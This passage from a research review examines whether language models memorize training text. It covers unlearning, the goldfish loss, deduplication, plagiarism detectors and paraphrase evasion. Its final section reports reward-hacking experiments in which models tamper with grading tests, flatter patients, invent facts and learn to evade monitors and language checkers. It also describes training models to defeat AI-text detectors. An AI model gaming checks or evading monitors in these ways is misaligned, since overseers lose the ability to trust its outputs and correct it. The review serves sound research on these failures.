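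Later studies mostly test knowledge instead of wording, but they find the same weakness. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models can regain unlearned biosecurity knowledge after training on harmless general-purpose data. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), similar sentence structure contributes more to this kind of recovery than a similar topic. One possible reason is that unlearning partly teaches a model to avoid a form of answer, and training on that form reverses the effect.

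*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports results for versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. After a modest amount of retraining, accuracy on the unlearned questions rose by 27 percentage points for the version unlearned with RMU and by 30 for one that used a variant of RMU. Some other versions barely recovered, but their general behaviour had collapsed. A model that can no longer answer anything may also fail to recover, so a failure to recover is evidence of removal only if the model still works.

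A low score before retraining doesn't guarantee resistance to relearning either. On questions about invented authors, the method in *BLADE* (2026) almost eliminated leakage, scoring 0.01 compared with 1.2 to 1.8 for well-known methods. Its performance still deteriorated after one pass of training on the forgotten data. This is weaker evidence than Hu and colleagues' result, since any model can learn facts from a text that contains them. The speed of relearning is more informative. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO regained the facts quickly. A newer method slowed the recovery, but a model retrained from scratch without the data learned the facts even more slowly. The difference suggests that the newer method left some trace of the data in the model.

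### Results that favour removal

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) provides the strongest evidence of lasting forgetting. It used its method, JensUn, to make a model unlearn facts on five topics, then retrained the model on two of the topics and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In a separate test within one topic, the model initially answered none of 20 questions correctly, and retraining on ten of them led to one correct answer among the other ten. Storing the weights at lower precision, which can also bring back unlearned knowledge, recovered nothing.

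The retraining was strong enough to recover knowledge in at least one other case. A variant of NPO, a rival method, was designed to resist relearning but rose to 58% when the researchers retrained it. The researchers chose settings without regard for the model's other abilities, so damage from 1,000 steps of retraining could have hidden some surviving knowledge. Even so, nine correct answers out of 60 is a small recovery.

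Differences in how much each method makes the model forget before retraining can also confound comparisons. A method that causes less forgetting leaves less to recover, which can make it look robust. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) controls for this by comparing models with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material and similar losses on ordinary text. In this comparison, the paper's method still led to lower accuracy after retraining.

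Hu and colleagues' results were also mixed. They trained a model to forget a *Harry Potter* character's name, then retrained it on excerpts that left the name out. The name came back in more than 70% of tests after light unlearning, and less often as the unlearning went further. With RMU, multiple-choice answers returned easily, but the researchers could not get the model to complete sentences again. So for some methods, the wording may be harder to restore than the knowledge. However, JensUn succeeded with short factual answers, and a passage that a model has seen hundreds of times may be harder to remove.

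## Can training keep a model from memorizing the text at all?

Penalties, filters and unlearning all act on a model that has already learned the passage, and blocking the exact copy may only lead the model to produce a close variant. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang and colleagues weakly steered a 2.8-billion-parameter model away from memorized continuations. Exact reproduction fell, but the share of outputs that were inexact but close in meaning to the source rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. If changes to pretraining keep the model from ever learning the exact wording, there is no highly probable copy to block.

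### Leaving some tokens out of the loss

Ordinary pretraining makes every token of a document more probable. The goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, introduced, skips some of them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens not skipped. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to produce them. The setting *k* determines the share of tokens skipped, so *k* = 4 skips about a quarter of them.

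When the model later continues the passage, it can produce most tokens from memory, but it has to predict the skipped ones from its general knowledge of the language. A wrong prediction changes the context for everything that follows. Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999 and each skipped token 0.95. With ordinary training, the model reproduces 256 tokens with a probability of 0.999<sup>256</sup>, or 77%. If the loss skips every third token, the probability is about 1%. For 16 tokens, the probabilities are 98% and 75%, so the model can still reproduce most short fragments.

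The loss has to skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage. If it skipped a random quarter each time, a given token would be skipped in all ten of ten copies only about once in a million cases. Skipping every fourth position fails too, because the passage can start anywhere in a training sequence. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash function, which turns the *h* preceding tokens into a number between 0 and 1. The loss skips the next token if that number is below 1/*k*. The same *h* tokens always give the same number, even if one copy of a news article has a different header or advertisements around it.

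If *h* is small, the model might never learn to finish some phrases, such as "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" when *h* = 7. A large *h* makes such losses rare, but a single altered token then changes the hash at more of the positions after it. Hans and colleagues suggest *h* = 13.

In a harsh test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles memorized 84 of them verbatim with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at *k* = 4. In a more realistic run, a 1.1-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With *k* at 3 or 4, its ROUGE-L scores mostly overlapped with those of a model that was never trained on the passages. At *k* = 4, 81% of the outputs first departed from the source at a skipped token, which supports the explanation that skipped tokens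 interrupt recall.

The protection requires some extra compute. At *k* = 4, a model must process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. Benchmark scores did not fall systematically.

### What the model learns anyway

Those results compare wording, but Hans and colleagues also tested for paraphrase, which few papers on preventing memorization do.

| Training | Exact match | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
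| Never saw the texts | 0% | 5% |
| Goldfish loss, *k* = 4 | 0% | 75% |
| Ordinary loss | 85% | 97% |

The BERTScore scale is presumably adjusted, since unrelated English texts normally score well above 5%. Hans and colleagues conclude that the model may still leak paraphrases of its training data. The comparison with a model that never saw the texts supports this better than a high similarity score alone would. But BERTScore also rises with shared words, and the model trained on three quarters of the tokens, so the 75% score probably reflects both copied fragments and real paraphrase. One sample output, continuing the opening of *Harry Potter*, follows the text for one more word and then turns to witches and families in the press, which is neither copying nor paraphrase.

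Traces of the wording also remain. Membership inference uses a model's probabilities to judge whether a text was in its training data. When Hans and colleagues allowed one false alarm per thousand unseen texts, a test based on the model's loss identified 97.6% of the training texts after ordinary training and 8.45% after goldfish training. A more sensitive test, which adjusts for how compressible each text is, still identified 88.5% after goldfish training. They also tried to extract passages by following 30 candidate continuations at once. The model with *k* = 3 resisted this, but at higher values of *k* the search recovered more than greedy decoding did. As with Obliviate, someone who supplied the missing tokens would presumably recover much of the rest.

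### Larger models and longer texts

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens, including book excerpts from Project Gutenberg. The largest model, trained with the ordinary loss, saw 500 of the excerpts 128 times each. Given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, it reproduced the next 8,000 exactly in 248 of the 500 cases.

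They then used the goldfish loss, skipping only 2% of tokens, chosen by a hash of the preceding 50 tokens. For excerpts seen 128 times, the 8-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-L over 500 tokens, which had mostly been above 0.95, fell to below 0.4. Unrelated texts score about 0.18. Skipping so few tokens can work because 500 tokens still contain about ten gaps. Scores still rose with model size and repetition.

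The same experiments show how easily a test can miss memorized text. Recall under the ordinary loss dropped sharply when the prompt began partway into the excerpt instead of at its start, although the weights were the same. Xu and colleagues propose using this effect to protect sensitive text by placing it deeper in the training sequences, but the text could still be in the weights.

*Apertus* (2025) describes the largest test of the goldfish loss, on open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens with the same 2% setting. ROUGE-L stayed near 0.18 even for excerpts that appeared 128 times in training. Greedy decoding often produced repetitive text, which by itself lowers ROUGE-L. But random sampling produced varied text with the same low scores, so repetition doesn't explain the low scores.

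The repetitive outputs contain a hint that the excerpts left a trace. The share of distinct tokens in the 70-billion-parameter model's output rose from 0.23 for unseen excerpts to 0.31 for those seen 128 times, so the model evidently responded differently to familiar text. ROUGE-L, the copy measure, rose only from 0.178 to 0.188. Neither of these larger tests measured paraphrase.

The protection failed for 22 of 10,672 excerpts, which scored at least 0.7. All 22 came from canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Web copies of these works break their lines in different places, and one extra line break changes the hash at the next 50 positions. Two copies with unrelated 2% masks skip the same token only about once in 2,500 positions, so between them the model trains on almost the whole text.

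### Near-copies that survive deduplication

Since repetition drives memorization, developers also delete repeated text before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large web dataset. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text ten times less often. This result covers only copied text, so it doesn't show whether the models also paraphrased less.

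A common way to deduplicate training data is to delete exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested how much altered copies contribute to memorization. They continued training small models on data that contained synthetic 100-token sequences and altered copies of each, then used membership inference to measure how strongly the models had memorized the originals. The table gives the effect of one altered copy on GPT-Neo 1.3B, as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy.

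| Altered copy | Effect |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore add more to memorization than one exact copy. Paraphrases contributed roughly in proportion to how much of the original wording they kept. Those written by GPT-4o shared about 29 four-token runs with the original, and those written by Llama shared about 8. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mostly on shared tokens and only a little on shared meaning, though they caution that larger models trained from scratch might differ.

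Altered copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues examined sequences that occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a dataset whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. Each sequence had about 4,000 further copies within 14 token edits. Deleting every copy that shares a 50-token run with the original would still leave about 2,500 within 20 edits. These sequences are unusually repetitive, and some come from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes. But in an earlier experiment, reported in *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), four well-spaced replacements in 100 tokens were enough for a copy to pass the check. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered the AUROC for detecting the original only from 0.90 to 0.87, while a single copy gave 0.59.

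Exact deduplication misses near-copies in the training data, just as a 10-gram filter misses them in the output. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tested a stricter form of removal. The researchers found sequences that a model completed verbatim, deleted all training text that shared an n-gram with them, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed some of the sequences verbatim. In some cases, shorter matching fragments had remained in the data. In others, the text was easy to predict, so completing it was not memorization.

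Google's own audits show a related shift. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports lower memorization rates than for earlier models, but approximate copies have become more common relative to exact ones. The ratio of approximate to exact copies was 1.5 for Gemma and 14 for Gemini 1.5. This could be because exact duplicates were removed more thoroughly than near duplicates, or because the models differ in other ways.

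### A guarantee that covers paraphrase

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the resulting model. For a training procedure *A*, two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible models, it requires

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Under differential privacy with ε at 1 and a negligible δ, including a training example makes no outcome more than about 2.7 times as likely. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence on an update and adding random noise. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) informally describes the guarantee as requiring a model trained on a secret to be similar to one trained without it. The bound applies to everything the model does, so it covers paraphrase as well as copying. But the protection weakens with every additional copy of the example, and Hans and colleagues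 note that it fails for documents that appear many times. In *The Secret Sharer*, private training also took 10 to 100 times as long, and the best private model had a 10% higher test loss. *VaultGemma* (2025) introduced what was then the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Tests detected no exact or approximate memorization, but the paper acknowledges that private models remain less useful than ordinary ones.

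### The same model with and without the text

In ordinary training data, a sentence that occurs often may also be simple, so it is hard to tell whether a model memorized it because of repetition or simplicity. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this by randomly choosing how often each text would occur. They trained pairs of models on the same web data. One model in each pair also received book passages, biographies and other texts, with 0 to 256 copies of each.

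The number of copies was assigned at random, so systematic differences between texts with many copies and texts with none must come from the copies. The other model in the pair, trained without the inserted texts, provides a baseline for how predictable they are. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens, so the two models were trained on nearly the same data. Counterfactual memorization uses the same comparison but requires hundreds of models to score individual texts. Hubble requires only two because it measures average effects over many texts.

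The pairs had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in the larger corpus, and the larger models memorized texts after fewer copies. By the end of training, the 1-billion-parameter model had not retained texts inserted only in the first quarter. It memorized more when the insertions came only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

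Given both findings, dilution and forgetting could explain part of Apertus's low scores. Its 128 copies were spread among 15 trillion tokens, about 180 times as many as the 83 billion among which Xu and colleagues spread the same number. Apertus also trained on about 3 trillion more tokens after the last of the excerpts. To measure how much the goldfish loss itself contributed, researchers would need to train an otherwise identical model with the ordinary loss.

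Hubble also shows that whether memorization is detected depends on the measure. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a clearly lower loss on Wikipedia passages inserted four times in its training data than on passages it had not seen, but a test of exact reproduction showed no difference until passages were inserted 16 times.

Wei and colleagues trained models on many different paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. The models could still supply the people's personal details. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-parameter model was even better at answering from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. This is compatible with Shilov and colleagues' finding, because Shilov's team measured memory for a particular wording, while Wei's measured memory for facts. A developer who replaced repeated passages with varied paraphrases could therefore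 lower the scores for memorized wording while making the facts easier to retrieve. The effect did not extend to every kind of content, since models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions could not answer the original questions.

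## What has plagiarism detection shown about matching words?

Universities and publishers checked for copied text long before chatbots existed, and people who copied often reworded the text to avoid detection. Plagiarism research therefore includes tests that are rare in the experiments on language models, such as measuring how well commercial detectors and human readers recognize reworded copies.

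### How text-matching software finds a source

Text-matching software has to compare a submission with millions of documents, so it first narrows the search. In one common design, a program cuts every document into overlapping runs of *k* words and uses a hash function to turn each run into a number. It stores some of these numbers, called fingerprints, in an index. For each new submission, the program computes fingerprints in the same way and looks them up. A slower comparison then checks the submission against the documents that share its fingerprints and finds where the matching passages start and end. Finally, the software reports what proportion of the submission matches.

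Storing every fingerprint would take too much space, so the program can keep only the smallest number in each window of *w* consecutive runs of *k* words. Any two documents that share *w* + *k* − 1 words in a row are then certain to share a stored fingerprint. With runs of five words and windows of four runs, that is eight words.

*Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of plagiarism. Verbatim plagiarism copies the exact words. Paraphrase plagiarism replaces words with synonyms, reorders them, or translates the text into another language and back. Idea plagiarism keeps the core content but condenses or expands it. Fingerprints still work when a few words are replaced, as long as enough runs of words stay intact. But a thorough paraphrase, a translation or a borrowed idea may share no run of words with its source.

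### Rewriting tools against Turnitin and PlagScan

Wahle's doctoral thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025), reports that two widely used text-matching systems, Turnitin and PlagScan, often miss machine-paraphrased text. The evidence comes from an earlier paper by Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021). The researchers assembled 160 documents from passages of Wikipedia articles, research preprints and student theses. A quarter of the documents contained unaltered copies of the passages. The rest contained the same passages after SpinBot or SpinnerChief, two commercial tools, had replaced words with synonyms. The researchers used SpinnerChief at two settings, one that tries to change every fourth word and one that tries to change every second word.

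The table gives the percentage of matching text that each system reported.

| Version | Turnitin, Wikipedia | Turnitin, preprints | PlagScan, Wikipedia | PlagScan, preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.7 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 44.6 |
| SpinnerChief, every fourth word | 74.5 | 58.5 | 19.1 | 9.2 |
| SpinnerChief, every second word | 50.1 | 38.8 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| SpinBot | 30.2 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

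Broken runs could explain most of the drop for SpinnerChief. If a tool replaces each word independently with probability *q*, the share of words that remain in unbroken runs of at least *k* words is

$$(1-q)^k\,\big(1+(k-1)\,q\big)$$

SpinnerChief actually replaced about 12.6% of the words at the lower setting and 19.4% at the higher one. For runs of six words, the formula gives 73% and 54%, close to Turnitin's 74.5% and 50.1% on Wikipedia, though Turnitin may count matches differently. SpinBot replaced about as many words as SpinnerChief's higher setting but hid the source better, perhaps because it also rewords whole phrases, such as changing "a mathematically rigorous approach to" to "a numerically thorough way to deal with".

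Both systems usually named the correct source when they found a match. A 30% match would probably still make a teacher look more closely, but in a longer essay with only a few copied paragraphs, the total could easily fall below the level that attracts attention. A low score can also mean the source isn't in the index. Turnitin reported a match of only 5.4% for unaltered passages from the theses.

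Wahle and colleagues also trained classifiers to judge from a single paragraph, without its source, whether a tool had rewritten it. They used about 200,000 Wikipedia paragraphs for training, roughly half of them rewritten by SpinBot. Longformer, a small language model designed for long texts, performed best overall. Its F1 score was 99.7% on new SpinBot text and 71.6% on text from SpinnerChief, a tool absent from the training data.

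Longformer was far better than people at detecting text rewritten by SpinBot, the tool it had trained on, and about as good as people on text rewritten by SpinnerChief. On SpinBot text, Longformer was almost perfect, while 73 people averaged 78.40%. In a separate test on SpinnerChief text, 32 people recruited largely from researchers on academic integrity averaged 65.6%. They saw only Wikipedia excerpts, and on Wikipedia text Longformer averaged about 65% over SpinnerChief's two settings. Neither result on SpinnerChief is impressive, since six of the ten excerpts were rewritten, and a person who called all of them rewritten would have scored 60%. Wahle's thesis concludes that such models were on a par with people or slightly worse, but it compares the human average on SpinBot text with Longformer's average of 73.42% on SpinnerChief's higher setting.

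The higher SpinnerChief setting made the source harder for Turnitin to match but the rewriting easier for most of the classifiers to recognize. The additional replacements probably gave the classifiers more evidence of rewriting, although the higher setting may also just produce text more like SpinBot's. Recognizing rewritten text doesn't establish plagiarism, because the classifiers would also flag an original essay that a student had run through SpinBot.

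Large language models leave far fewer matching words when they paraphrase. In *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 and a smaller model, T5, to paraphrase the same kinds of text. The models wrote several versions of each passage, and the researchers selected ones with low word overlap (measured by ROUGE-L and BLEU) but high similarity in meaning (measured by BERTScore and a similar metric). For a sentence saying that Bill Gates pursued business and philanthropic endeavors later in his career, two candidates had almost the same BERTScore, 0.84 and 0.83, but ROUGE-L scores of 0.64 and 0.35. The researchers chose the one with less overlap, "Gates focused on business and charitable efforts later in his career."

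Fifty people read single paragraphs from scientific papers and judged whether a machine had paraphrased each one. They were right 82% of the time for SpinnerChief's text but only 53% for GPT-3's, where guessing would give 50%. PlagScan did no better than chance on GPT-3's paraphrases. The best detector was GPT-3, with an F1 of about 65%.

The overlap was low partly because the paraphrases were selected with a rule that favored different wording. Wahle and colleagues found that larger models kept the meaning better but also repeated more of the source's words. Without the rule, more of the paraphrases would have been close to copies.

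### Tortured phrases

Some rewritten papers got into journals but were recognizable by their wording. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) gave that name to odd substitutes for established scientific terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "flag to clamor" for signal to noise, and "arbitrary timberland" for the machine learning method random forest. In May 2021 they searched a large database of publications for 30 such phrases. The journal with the most matches was *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, which by their estimate had accepted around 500 questionable articles.

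When Cabanac and colleagues entered the correct terms into SpinBot, it produced the same tortured phrases. This is good evidence that at least some authors used such a tool, though the researchers inferred this from the text rather than observing it. They note that repeated automatic translation could also explain some passages.

One article on logistics contains a reworded abstract from a study of Turkish tweets, in which random forests have become an "arbitrary timberland arrangement". In a second reworded abstract, CNN (convolutional neural network) has become "Cable News Network". But the first abstract keeps all five accuracy rates from the tweet study, including 89.97% for banking and 63.68% for retail. A search for these numbers could have found the source despite the rewording. Searching for names and figures could also help find the source of a model's output, if the model has kept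 them.

These phrases are now used for detection themselves. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program described in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), searches the scientific literature for known tortured phrases, and a person then checks each match. The check is needed because articles about tortured phrases also contain them. Finding new ones also requires human judgment. The best method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) found 87% of the tortured phrases in a test, but 39% of the phrases it flagged were legitimate.

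Publishers are still removing such papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 papers from three conference proceedings after someone flagged their tortured phrases. One paper used "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", presumably in place of "smart grids" and "smart homes".

These cases show that reworded text can evade one check and still be caught by a later one. They don't show how often this happens, because the search finds only clumsy rewriting. The odd phrases arose because a tool replaced words regardless of context. A modern language model would rarely make that mistake, so the absence of odd synonyms in its output is weak evidence that it hasn't reworded a source.

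### When a language model is the author

Lee and colleagues looked for all three kinds of plagiarism in text generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model. For each text, a search engine retrieved the ten most similar documents from OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data. A second program then found the most similar passages between the generated text and each retrieved document. For paraphrases, the researchers added a classifier and a check that both passages contained the same names and figures.

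This procedure misses many cases. In one of the researchers' tests, it found 87% of the verbatim cases, 79% of the paraphrases and only 30% of the borrowed ideas. Because it checks names and figures, it also would not count an output like the one Kassem aimed for, in which the model replaces an address with an invented one.

The researchers then trained the smallest GPT-2 model further on patent claims, COVID-19 papers or abstracts of research papers. Each model generated 10,000 texts, choosing each token from the 40 most probable. The table shows how many of these texts matched the original pretraining data.

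| Model | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 65 | 32 | 38 |
| After training on patent claims | 0 | 171 | 161 |
| After training on COVID-19 papers | 0 | 79 | 122 |
| After training on abstracts | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nothing in the patent model's training penalized copying, yet its results match the pattern that evasion would produce, with no verbatim copies and five times as many paraphrases. Patent claims are formulaic, so the output of a model that has learned to write them will resemble similar text in the pretraining data, whether or not the model memorized it. Lee and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they trained another version without the 30% of patent claims that GPT-2 found most predictable, the number of paraphrases per 5,000 texts fell from 109 to 79. Running recent patents by human authors through the same procedure would show how many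 matches arise without memorization.

In one of the paper's examples, the model trained on COVID-19 papers wrote that cardiovascular disease, diabetes and hypertension raise the risk of severe illness, and the procedure matched this to a similar sentence in a training document. Many researchers reported that finding, so the match is poor evidence that the model drew on any one paper.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, relied on experts instead. They asked 13 language processing researchers to examine 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote 36 of them for the study as proposals on the experts' own topics. The other 14 were published examples from the developers of two AI research systems. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source, then score each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the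 method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers.

For every score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies. These authors confirmed copying in 12 of the 50 proposals, or 24%. The figure rises to 36% with the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. One proposal closely followed a published method but renamed its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". In an earlier study, experts who were not looking for copying had judged the same system's proposals more novel than human ones.

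The instructions could have led the experts to find too much plagiarism. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by at least two points. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show whether the models borrowed more than people do. It also doesn't show that Claude had memorized the sources, because the system that wrote the proposals first retrieved related papers and gave them to the model, so an idea could have come from the prompt.

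The same system had its own filter, in which a language model searched a database for similar papers, compared the closest ones with each proposal, and discarded the proposal if it found a substantial match. This removed only about 1% of proposals, and every document that the experts scored 5 had passed such a filter. Turnitin did not find the source of any of the confirmed cases, while OpenScholar, an academic search system that compares embeddings, found one.

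To find out where detection fails, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers. The next table shows how often each detector recognized the plagiarism.

| Detector | Source supplied | Had to search for the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 68.5% |
| OpenScholar | not tested | 0% |
| Turnitin | not tested | 0% |

The researchers tested OpenScholar and Turnitin on only 36 of the papers. The language models usually recognized a reworded idea when they had both documents, so the main difficulty was finding the source. But every proposal in this test was plagiarized, so the results don't show how often the models would flag an original one as plagiarized.

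### Who wrote a text and where it came from

Detectors of AI-written text estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. They don't look for a source, as plagiarism detectors do. Cabanac and colleagues used an early detector, built to recognize GPT-2, on a paper about heart valves that contained a reworded description of a water leak detector. The reworded passage scored 88%, while the original description scored 3.5%. An exact copy of the original would also have scored 3.5%, so the detector was responding to the rewriting and not to the copying. If a model recited a journalist's article word for word, such a detector could likewise classify the output as human-written.

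Machine translation can also raise the score. In a small sample of Chinese abstracts translated into English with Google Translate, the detector gave 36% of the abstracts a score of at least 90%.

Training can also change these scores considerably. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (2024), Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against such detectors. One OpenAI detector's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.63, while the model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. When the researchers allowed a larger rise in perplexity, the AUROC fell to 0.30, which is worse than chance. Detectors not used in the training also became less accurate.

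The experiment did not measure memorization, so it is not evidence that a model would keep a passage and disguise it. It does show that training against one detector can also defeat others. A second, similar measure of overlap may therefore not be an independent check on a model trained with a copying penalty.

### What carries over to training a model

A measure that compares words will miss the same paraphrase whether a student or a model wrote it. People who plagiarize want a source's content and reword it to hide where it came from. But training only optimizes a score, and Kassem's models sometimes replaced the facts or wrote nonsense instead of paraphrasing.

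Training against a copy detector is more like plagiarism when it also rewards keeping the content. In the GPT-3 study, Wahle and colleagues selected paraphrases that changed the wording but kept a similar meaning. A developer who combines a copying penalty with a reward for accurate answers creates similar pressure to reword text while keeping its meaning, even if no one intends to disguise a source.

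Developers who penalize copying from a known set of passages have an advantage over teachers and publishers because they can give the detector both the output and the source, as in the test where language models recognized 89% of disguised papers. An output filter that searches an entire training corpus would still need to find the source first.

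## When do penalties teach evasion in reward-hacking experiments?

Few researchers have trained a language model against a copy detector, but many have penalized other unwanted behaviour and recorded what the model did next. Most of this work concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a model that writes programs might tamper with the tests used to grade them. The researchers usually build the task and know which outputs involve cheating, so they can tell whether a model has stopped cheating or learned to evade the monitor.

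### Stopping and hiding earn the same reward

A model can avoid a monitor's penalty by answering honestly or by cheating in a way the monitor misses, just as it can avoid a copying penalty by forgetting the text or rewording it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how training with automatic checkers reinforces both correct answers and wrong answers that the checkers accept, so the average reward can rise while real performance falls.

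A model can learn to exploit a checker's mistakes only if they follow a pattern. Suppose a checker misses one cheat in ten at random. The same cheat may pass on one attempt and fail on the next, and rewording it doesn't improve its chances. If the checker instead misses every cheat with a certain feature, those cheats earn the full reward each time, and training makes the feature more common.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors and conclude that their structure matters more than their rate. For random errors, one number summarizes the effect on training:

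$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Here ρ⁺ is the share of bad outputs that the checker accepts, and ρ⁻ is the share of good outputs that it rejects. If the reward is either 1 or 0, *J* is the gap in average reward between good and bad outputs. *J* is 0.8 for a checker that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad outputs, 0.4 for one that is right 70% of the time, and 0 for a coin toss. As long as *J* is positive, training still moves in the right direction, usually more slowly. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed at 30%.

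In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random and systematic checker errors by training two models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on decimal arithmetic. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. A systematic error, accepting any answer that contained a particular word, did lasting damage that varied with the word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker. It stalled at 64.3% when the word was one that tends to open ordinary solutions, and fell to 0.6% when the word usually appeared in a style of answer that was wrong.

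To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how well each pattern *t* fits the real task:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y)\,\big|\,t \text{ occurs in } y\big]$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of an output *y* under a perfect checker, and *C*(*t*) is the average of $A^*(y)$ over the outputs that contain the pattern. Models exploited patterns that were common before training, whether *C*(*t*) was positive or negative. They also learned rare patterns that tended to accompany correct answers, but rare patterns that accompanied wrong answers disappeared. So a loophole is easiest to learn if the model already uses it sometimes and using it doesn't interfere with the rest of the task.

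One checker in these experiments closely resembles a copy detector. It judged the form of the text, rejecting every answer in English, including the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language-identification software. Both models changed the form of their answers while keeping the content, and both then improved at arithmetic.

### Ten runs against each monitor

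The most detailed study of penalties is Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks that each have a loophole. They ran every setup with ten random seeds.

| Task | What earns reward | How the model can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 points for passing all tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Tamper with the tests |
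| Answers to patients | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess | Go along with the patient |
| Short biographies | Truth, quality and detail, with detail counting double | Invent facts |

The model found the loopholes without prompting. On the programming task, all ten runs without a monitor ended in reward hacking, which Wong and colleagues define as cheating more often than answering correctly. They also count runs in which the model's output degenerates.

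The experiments tested two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, trained on examples of deception in unrelated data. The other was a judge, a much larger model (Qwen3 235B) that read each answer and rated how strongly it looked like reward hacking. If the monitor's score passed a threshold, the answer lost as many points as a correct program earns.

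Most of the penalized runs still ended in reward hacking. With the loophole closed, models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors by reversing a random share of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and preserving performance. The researchers attribute this to the random errors, which have no pattern for a model to learn.

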